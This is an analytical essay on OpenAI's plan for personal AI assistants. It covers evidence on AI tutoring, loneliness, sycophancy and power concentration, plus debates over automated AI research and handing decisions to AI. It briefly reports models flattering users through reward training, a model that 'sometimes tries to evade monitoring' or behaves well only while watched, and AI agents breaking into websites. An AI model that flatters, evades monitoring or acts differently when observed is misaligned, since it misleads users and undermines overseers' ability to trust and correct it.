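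*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial at the University of Maryland in which an AI tutor seems to have harmed students' learning outcomes. The trial involved 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. The losses were larger for students whose parents had not been to university.

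The Maryland result is less certain than it looks. Across all courses the loss was 0.29 SD, and the statistical evidence was weaker. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, calls the study important but questions the simple reading. Participation in the university's online learning system also fell, by 0.90 SD. Some of this drop may only mean that students asked the tutor instead of opening the course pages. But if a course gives marks for homework or participation, students who skip them can get a lower grade even if they learn just as much.

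The most important difference between the two trials is probably who decided how students used the AI. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, while the Maryland students got a tutor on top of courses that already had their own exercises. A much larger trial, with 7,200 students, supports this explanation. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors built whatever AI tools they thought would suit their classes. Many made coaches that asked questions or practice partners for exams, and most required students to try a problem before seeing the answer. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 SD, depending on the method of analysis. Some of the gain may have come from instructors rethinking their courses, since the comparison classes had to wait a term to do the same.

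Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that a tool's design strongly affects how much students learn. Nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practised maths with a plain chatbot, with a version that gave hints, or without AI. Compared with the students who had no AI, those with the plain chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. The version with hints mostly avoided this loss.

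But even a well-designed tutor doesn't help if students ignore it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, in American middle schools. Almost every student tried it, but the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The gains were about the same as from practice without AI. In another trial, described in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) got their most encouraging results when students had to master one kind of problem before moving on, but these were only marginally significant.

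Ordinary chatbots can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic in a supervised session. Using an off-the-shelf AI raised their test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later, though their essays hardly changed. In *StudentBench* (2026), which had 2,383 participants, an hour of AI tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, worked as well as an hour with a human tutor. These students had set time aside to learn. Over a whole term, students are tempted more often to let the AI do the exercise for them.

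Dots make that easier because their purpose is to finish the job, while a good tutor often holds back the answer. For most errands, people want the job finished, since few want to learn how price-match policies work. But the June plan also includes "learn a new skill" among its examples. A dot could help with that if, for instance, a user told it to correct their Spanish emails rather than write them, and it remembered.

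### Loneliness and reliance

Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

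The researchers say they can't tell whether AI makes young people lonelier or lonely young people turn to AI. A third factor could cause both. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that, in the same study, safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships were more strongly linked to well-being than online habits were.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of young people have little support at home, and that 40% of this group are lonely and 50% use an AI companion. In the better-supported half, 15% are lonely and 16% use one. Even if the AI had no effect on anyone, 34% of users would be lonely, compared with 24% of non-users, only because users are more likely to come from the group with little support.

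Experiments can avoid this problem, but only if researchers randomise how much people use a chatbot. In 2025 Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of ChatGPT conversation for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But the participants chose how much to use it, so this finding has the same weakness as Gallup's.

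In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to lose access to AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking the AI.

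The effect is small, because a change of 0.10 SD moves an average person only from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. In the two-week group, 42% of the comments described little or no change in their social lives. The effect is also uncertain, because the researchers chose a sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, the participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the two-week group finished the study compared with 74% of the one-day group. General well-being and mood didn't improve detectably. Still, the study is better evidence than a survey would be that AI can make people somewhat lonelier even when they don't use it for company.

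The two groups worked about the same number of hours, though the study didn't measure how much they got done. At the follow-up, the people who had gone without AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their own choices, by 0.18 SD each. This counts somewhat against the plan's claim that AI increases people's capabilities. But part of the effect may be pride at having managed two weeks without AI, and neither difference was significant at the end of the two weeks.

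The effect of dots on loneliness is hard to predict. If a dot deals with an insurer's phone menu, its user loses no human contact worth keeping and may gain an hour for friends. But if it finds a plumber, the user may not ask the neighbour who knows one. People who stopped using ChatGPT benefited more if they had had accounts for longer, but the benefit didn't depend on how many minutes a day they had used it. If that pattern holds, an assistant that takes up very little of its user's time could still displace contact with other people.

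### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model agrees with its users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy comes largely from training on people's approval. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose flattering answers slightly more often, the reward model gives flattery a small advantage.

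Training can turn people's slight preference for flattery into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose people prefer a flattering answer to an equally informative blunt one 55% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, the difference in reward between the two answers is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers use a setting called β to limit how far training can move the model from its earlier behaviour. In theory, full training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.2/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, so a model that flattered half the time before training would flatter 88% of the time afterward.

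In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and with the users who tried it first. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

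User ratings are unlikely to correct flattery in AI models because people often like flattering answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers about a personal conflict made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated these answers as better and trusted the model more.

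Developers measure sycophancy by giving a model prompts that invite it, such as a confident but false claim, and counting the sycophantic replies. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave such replies to fewer than 6% of these prompts, down from 14.5% for GPT-4o. That is good progress on questions with a clear answer. Excessive agreement is much harder to define when somebody asks whether to leave their job, and a model that learns to disagree as a rule would be no more useful than a sycophantic one.

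Short tests may also miss what happens once an assistant has a long record of its user. Jain and colleagues tested models with real conversation histories from 38 people and found that a stored profile of the user often made the models agree with them more. Dots rely heavily on such profiles. It is unclear how sycophantic the models behind them are after months of use by the same person.

An assistant has less room for flattery when it runs errands than when it converses, because the user can see whether a refund arrived. But agreeing with a bad plan does more damage when the assistant can also act on it. If a user wants to spend their savings on inventory for an online shop, a sycophantic chatbot will praise the plan, while a sycophantic dot might also prepare the order. Asking the user to approve the order wouldn't help much, since they already like the idea.

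### Most value, not most time

Simo wants ChatGPT to deliver the most value rather than take up the most time, which is a good standard for an assistant and an unusual one for a company that also sells advertising. But in the plan, Simo also promises a chat model that people "love to talk to" and says ChatGPT will become "indispensable". One reader replied that they do better when they can treat ChatGPT as a close friend, and credited GPT-4o with helping them come off an antidepressant and open up to their human friends again. Measuring time spent in the app wouldn't show whether a user is like this reader or has stopped seeing their friends.

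OpenAI mostly publishes figures for use, which say little about whether it meets Simo's standard. Other figures would say more:

| Figure | What it would show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users and tokens | How much people use the assistant | Failed and repeated tasks count too |
| User's minutes per finished task, including checking | Whether delegating saves effort | Leaves out tasks that weren't worth doing |
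| Share of tasks the user later had to correct or undo | Whether the work was right | Users don't notice every mistake |
| Payment people would accept to give up the assistant | How much they value it | Dependence raises the price too |
| Progress on goals the user set beforehand, with and without a dot | Whether it helps people do what they want | Needs a trial lasting months |

There is already some evidence on the fourth figure. Everyone in the trial by Zhao and colleagues had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, or about $2,080 a year. OpenAI's LifeVal survey implied that American adults would pay around three times as much for an assistant. But that was for a perfect assistant, and the trial excluded people who would have asked for more than $40 a week.

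The last figure would be the most convincing, and OpenAI could get it fairly easily. It is already releasing dots to Plus subscribers gradually. It could ask volunteers what they want to get done in the next three months, then choose at random who gets a dot first. Detecting an effect as small as 0.10 SD would take about 1,600 people in each group, a tiny share of ChatGPT's subscribers. OpenAI could also ask the volunteers how often they see their friends.

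## Whether a personal assistant for everyone would spread power

A dot could help every one of its users and still leave most people with less influence over their society, because the employers, insurers and governments they deal with will have AI too, and often better AI. Altman and Pachocki expect wide access to have the opposite effect. Put in order, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

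1. Concentrated power makes societies fragile, and widely shared power makes them more resilient, adaptable and free.
2. Giving many people access to advanced AI spreads power.
3. Everyone should therefore have a personal AGI.

The claim about fragility seems mostly right, though too simple. In the eighteenth century, every member of Poland-Lithuania's parliament had a veto, and the resulting paralysis helped its neighbours divide the country among themselves. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but writes in a personal capacity, makes the related claim in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that the American founders wanted powers that check one another and did not try to spread power as widely as possible.

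The claim that access spreads power is much less secure, because Altman and Pachocki support it mainly with a comparison to electricity. They don't treat access as sufficient, and say that privacy, affordability, open ecosystems and public oversight also matter.

### How electricity reached American farms

Altman and Pachocki ask readers to imagine electricity arriving in a rural American town in the 1920s. But in 1935, 53 years after the first central power station opened, only about 11% of American farms had electricity. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, explains that most utilities doubted they would recover the upfront cost of serving farms.

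In May 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), and Congress set aside $100 million for it. The REA first tried to work with private power companies, but they were unable or unwilling to accept its terms, according to *Rural Electrification Administration 1934-1941*. It then lent mostly to cooperatives, a form of business that farmers already used for buying supplies. The cooperatives' customers were also their members and shareholders.

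Private companies had suggested prices of $1,500 to $2,000 a mile for power lines. By 1939 the REA's borrowers were building them for less than $825 a mile, according to Living New Deal's *Rural Electrification Administration (REA) (1935)*. By 1943 the agency had lent $466 million and more than a million customers had power. Almost 97% of farms had electricity by 1960.

This history supports public finance and user ownership at least as much as it supports OpenAI's plan. The loans came to less than $466 per customer. On the REA's later terms of 2% interest over 35 years, repaying that sum would cost under $19 a year, and the line would be paid off after 35 years. A loan would suit an assistant badly because inference costs money every day for as long as the assistant is used.

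OpenAI has asked governments to subsidise access to language models and to think about it as they think about access to electricity. *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*, published in Tech Policy Press, classes these proposals as "Public costs, private gains". The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) largely avoided that problem, since its borrowers had to repay the money and the farmers owned the lines. Electricity made farm life easier, but farmers had a vote on how the service was run because they were members of the cooperative, and ChatGPT users have no such vote.

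Altman and Pachocki also write that by the end of the century, the average lifespan had risen by about 23 years and average inflation-adjusted income by "about 50% or so". The lifespan figure is about right, since American life expectancy rose from roughly 54 years in 1920 to 77 in 2000. The income figure is far too low. In the official national accounts, which begin in 1929, output per person rose about fivefold by 2000, from about $9,800 to $50,000 in 2017 dollars, and after-tax personal income per person more than quadrupled.

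The mistake understates how much richer Americans became, so correcting it doesn't weaken the plan's case. But neither number measures how much of the growth came from electricity. The economists Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback found in 2015 that the REA's early loans raised crop output and productivity but had much smaller effects outside farming.

### From access to power

An AI company can change what its assistant recommends, refuses or remembers, whereas a power line works the same way whatever the customer plugs into it. The company can also raise the price, lower usage limits or withdraw the product. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people protested. Users had some influence over the timing, but OpenAI still decided to retire the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

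Companies also keep their strongest models for themselves, at least for a while. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies consider certain models under development too powerful ever to release. In *Don’t go quietly into the AI night*, Cohen (2026) describes a "technical clergy" that builds the best systems, gets privileged access to them and decides which capabilities everyone else may use. This description is fairly accurate, although Cohen runs a company that sells infrastructure for AI agents and so has a commercial reason to encourage distrust of the big laboratories.

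An assistant that everyone uses could even concentrate power. Suppose 100 million people let the same model choose their electricity supplier, and its maker makes a small change that moves 2% of them to a different one. Two million people would switch without being able to tell why. No salesperson has had that much influence, and the maker's influence would grow with every new user. Altman seems to share the general worry. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports an August interview in which he warned that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI, with nobody else having a say.

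### If human labour loses its value

Even equal access to equally good assistants might not keep people powerful. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending, much of which comes out of wages, makes up about 70%.

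If AI does most of the work, money no longer flows mainly to workers. A state that can live on taxes from AI companies also has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their people. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, as long as competition keeps pushing companies and governments to choose the cheaper and faster option.

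A wage negotiation shows why a personal assistant wouldn't fully solve the problem. In this invented example, a day's work is worth $200 to an employer, and the worker won't accept less than $80:

| What the employer could do instead | Most the employer will pay | Wage if they split the difference | Wage if the worker's assistant negotiates perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the work undone | $200 | $140 | $200 |
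| Have AI do it for $100 | $100 | $90 | $100 |
| Have AI do it for $20 | $20 | No deal | No deal |

A good assistant can help the worker get a larger share of the gap between the two limits, though the employer will probably have an assistant too. The worker's assistant also can't stop the employer's limit from falling. When AI costs $100 a day, even the best negotiator gets the worker less than an ordinary compromise did before.

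Ball accepts much of this argument. Ball writes that political power has always rested on labour, and that people could lose their influence even if they continue to vote. The June plan, by contrast, aims to spread power mainly by giving people access to AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines *Gradual Disempowerment* as one of two scenarios and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress while people slowly lose power. The idea that influence depends on work also has counterexamples. Pensioners supply little labour, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their benefits. Norway has lived partly on oil for half a century and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among working voters and that Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. I think the argument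 describes a serious possibility but gives no good way to estimate how likely it is. Much depends on whether voters act while governments still need them.

OpenAI has proposed measures that address incomes more directly than an assistant would. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that they include higher taxes on capital, a tax tied to automation, a public wealth fund and a bigger say for workers in how their employers use AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution makes people dependent on the state that pays them. Alaska, a small example, pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half.

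One remedy they suggest is "AI delegates" that faithfully advocate for people's interests and can keep up with faster competitors. This is close to a personal AGI. A delegate has to be loyal to its user, which is harder to guarantee if its maker earns money from advertisers or shops.

### Competition, open models and public oversight

Altman and Greg Brockman argue in OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". Meta, Google and others already offer rival assistants, so OpenAI can't raise its prices freely. But competition mainly protects people from terms they can avoid by switching to another company, and only if they can switch easily. If a user would need ten hours to give a new assistant the information the old one had, and values an hour at $15, the old provider can make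 its terms up to $150 worse before the user gains by leaving.

Data portability makes it easier for users to switch providers. Extending the European portability right to the profile a company builds from a user's chats, including the user's corrections, would be an easy way to give users more bargaining power with the provider.

Open models offer stronger protection because a company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. They may also be nearly good enough, since the Chinese open model GLM-5.1 came close to GPT-5.5 on *Claw-Anything*. GLM-5.1 is far too large for a home computer, so most people would have to rent it, but they could choose among several hosting companies.

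Public oversight is the least developed of these replies. OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems. It admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this and promised to experiment. It funded ten small experiments that year, but ChatGPT users still can't vote on anything binding, and the June plan mentions public oversight without describing any. American electricity companies usually need a state commission's approval to raise their prices. A similar body for assistants could require several months' notice before a company withdraws one that people rely on.

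### People who never had an expert

Access to an assistant would probably help most where people have rights they don't use. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. According to the health research organisation KFF, people insured through the federal health insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, although insurers reversed 44% of the denials they did appeal.

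At those rates, 1,000 denied claims lead to fewer than ten appeals and about four reversals. If assistants raised appeals to 200, the new cases would be weaker on average, but even if only a quarter of all appeals succeeded, there would be 50 reversals. Insurers might respond with their own AI or stricter policies, which would reduce the gain but probably not eliminate it.

The patient in this example gains power even if the insurer has a better model, because the insurer has to follow rules and an outside reviewer can overrule it. The worker in the wage negotiation has no such protection, since the employer can say no. The power an assistant gives its user therefore depends heavily on the rights the user already has, and a well-written complaint achieves little in a country where courts ignore poor people.

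### Attackers and resilience

Wide access also helps people who want to do harm. In October 2026, a hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). If one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users wanted to cause mass harm, that would be 1,200 people. Safeguards that stopped 99% of them would leave 12, or about 80 if everyone on Earth had an assistant. Eighty more people committing fraud would make little difference, but even one person engineering a disease could be too many. Ball writes that the balance of power is wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people.

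OpenAI's answer is resilience, by which Altman and Pachocki mean the organisations, systems and people that help a society anticipate, withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI. They argue that if power is widely distributed, more of the world can help build these defences. As an example, they say cars became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests.

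This works fairly well for software, since one repair can protect everyone who installs it. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how AI systems found many critical flaws in October as part of an urgent effort to secure software worldwide. Ball expects other capabilities to set off similar races between defenders and attackers. A defence against a new biological virus takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

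The history of cars is less reassuring than it seems. Societies could take decades to make cars safer because each crash killed only a few people. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but the American government didn't require seatbelts in new cars until 1968. In 1921 about 24 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove, compared with a little more than one today.

Driving licences and crash tests also restrict who may drive and what companies may sell, so resilience in this sense includes limits on access. OpenAI already supports some such limits. In a policy agenda published five days before the June plan, OpenAI (2026) called for "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defence, which would give vetted defenders access to them. That is sensible, but it means that OpenAI and governments decide who gets the most capable AI, and that some of the inequality the plan warns about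 would be a safety measure.

### Automating AI research

Altman and Pachocki write that automating everything would be dangerous and that people should set the direction, yet one of their three goals is to automate AI research. This goal is compatible with their warning if people still choose what the AI studies. They want to automate research because they think researchers need AI's help to solve alignment.

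Even if everyone had a personal AGI, the gap between OpenAI and its users could still widen. Suppose the company uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it. If automation makes progress five times as fast, those three months would bring as much progress as 15 months do now.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarises a September essay in which Pachocki worries openly about the pace of AI development. Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build ever more capable successors, within a few years, and thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences. He writes that OpenAI will stop scaling up its models unilaterally if it has to, but also calls for international coordination. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, pointed out that the essay appeared on the day OpenAI announced how much work its research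 agents were already doing.

The Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (Huxiu, 2026) objects to Pachocki's plan to build an automated researcher to work on alignment. Pachocki admits that OpenAI's main method of monitoring models, reading their written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. The commentary objects that his plan would rely on AI that people don't understand to help them understand AI.

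The objection is good but not decisive, because people can often check a solution they could not have found. A programmer can test a bug fix without knowing how the AI came up with it. Alignment is harder to check this way, since a model may behave well only while it thinks someone is watching, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes tries to evade monitoring.

### An international body that could slow AI down

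The plan calls for an international organisation that would let the world slow frontier development when safety work and society's defences need time to catch up. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* describes OpenAI's earlier proposal, from 2023, for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Companies would follow the agency's rules voluntarily at first, and national governments would then put them into law.

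Altman and Pachocki don't say who would belong to the organisation, what would trigger a slowdown or how the organisation would enforce one. The nuclear agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't itself punish a country. A body strong enough to stop OpenAI, Google and their Chinese competitors would also be a large concentration of power, which is dangerous according to the plan's first premise. Ball suggests keeping collective action on the most serious risks as narrow and modest as possible, which would help limit that power.

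Huxiu also objects that a slowdown prevents countries that are behind from ever catching up. On this view, international standards and audits would protect the current leaders' advantage by law. That is a real disadvantage for those countries, and the organisation would probably have to offer them something in return, such as access to the leading models. A personal AGI for everyone could be part of that offer if it came with guarantees that OpenAI couldn't later withdraw.

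On 30 November Altman and Brockman made the idea slightly more specific. They proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls evolving limits a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since having to demonstrate safety first could be demanding. But the limits won't restrain anyone until there is agreement on who may change them.

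Downes also notes that OpenAI cites perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The measure is precise and hard to dispute, but it doesn't account for a model's tools or how many copies run at once. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had the same perplexity together as one of them had alone.

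### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about how much people should eventually let AI decide. On 25 November Mills reported that many Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand some authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning, similar to the case for self-driving cars, is that once AI makes better decisions than people in some area, refusing to use it leads to avoidable deaths.

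Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and once suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said people should have agency over the future. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI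 and free will*). He did not address his earlier remarks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

The belief that people will lose control extends beyond Anthropic. In a lecture at Harvard, Ball called it the industry's "silent consensus" and said people share it because they think losing control is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who didn't want a benevolent AI to rule humanity but saw no other option. One anonymous conversation is weak evidence of how common the view is, though it fits Ball's description.

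The companies' positions are closer than their statements suggest. Anthropic says it trains its models not to undermine human oversight, while OpenAI is building an automated researcher and expects people eventually to leave their purchases entirely to an agent. Both companies want AI to make many decisions. It matters more whether people can go back to making those decisions themselves. Someone who lets a dot choose the groceries can start choosing them again next week. But a hospital that has let AI make every diagnosis for 20 years may no longer employ anyone who could take over, even if the law still gives doctors the final say.
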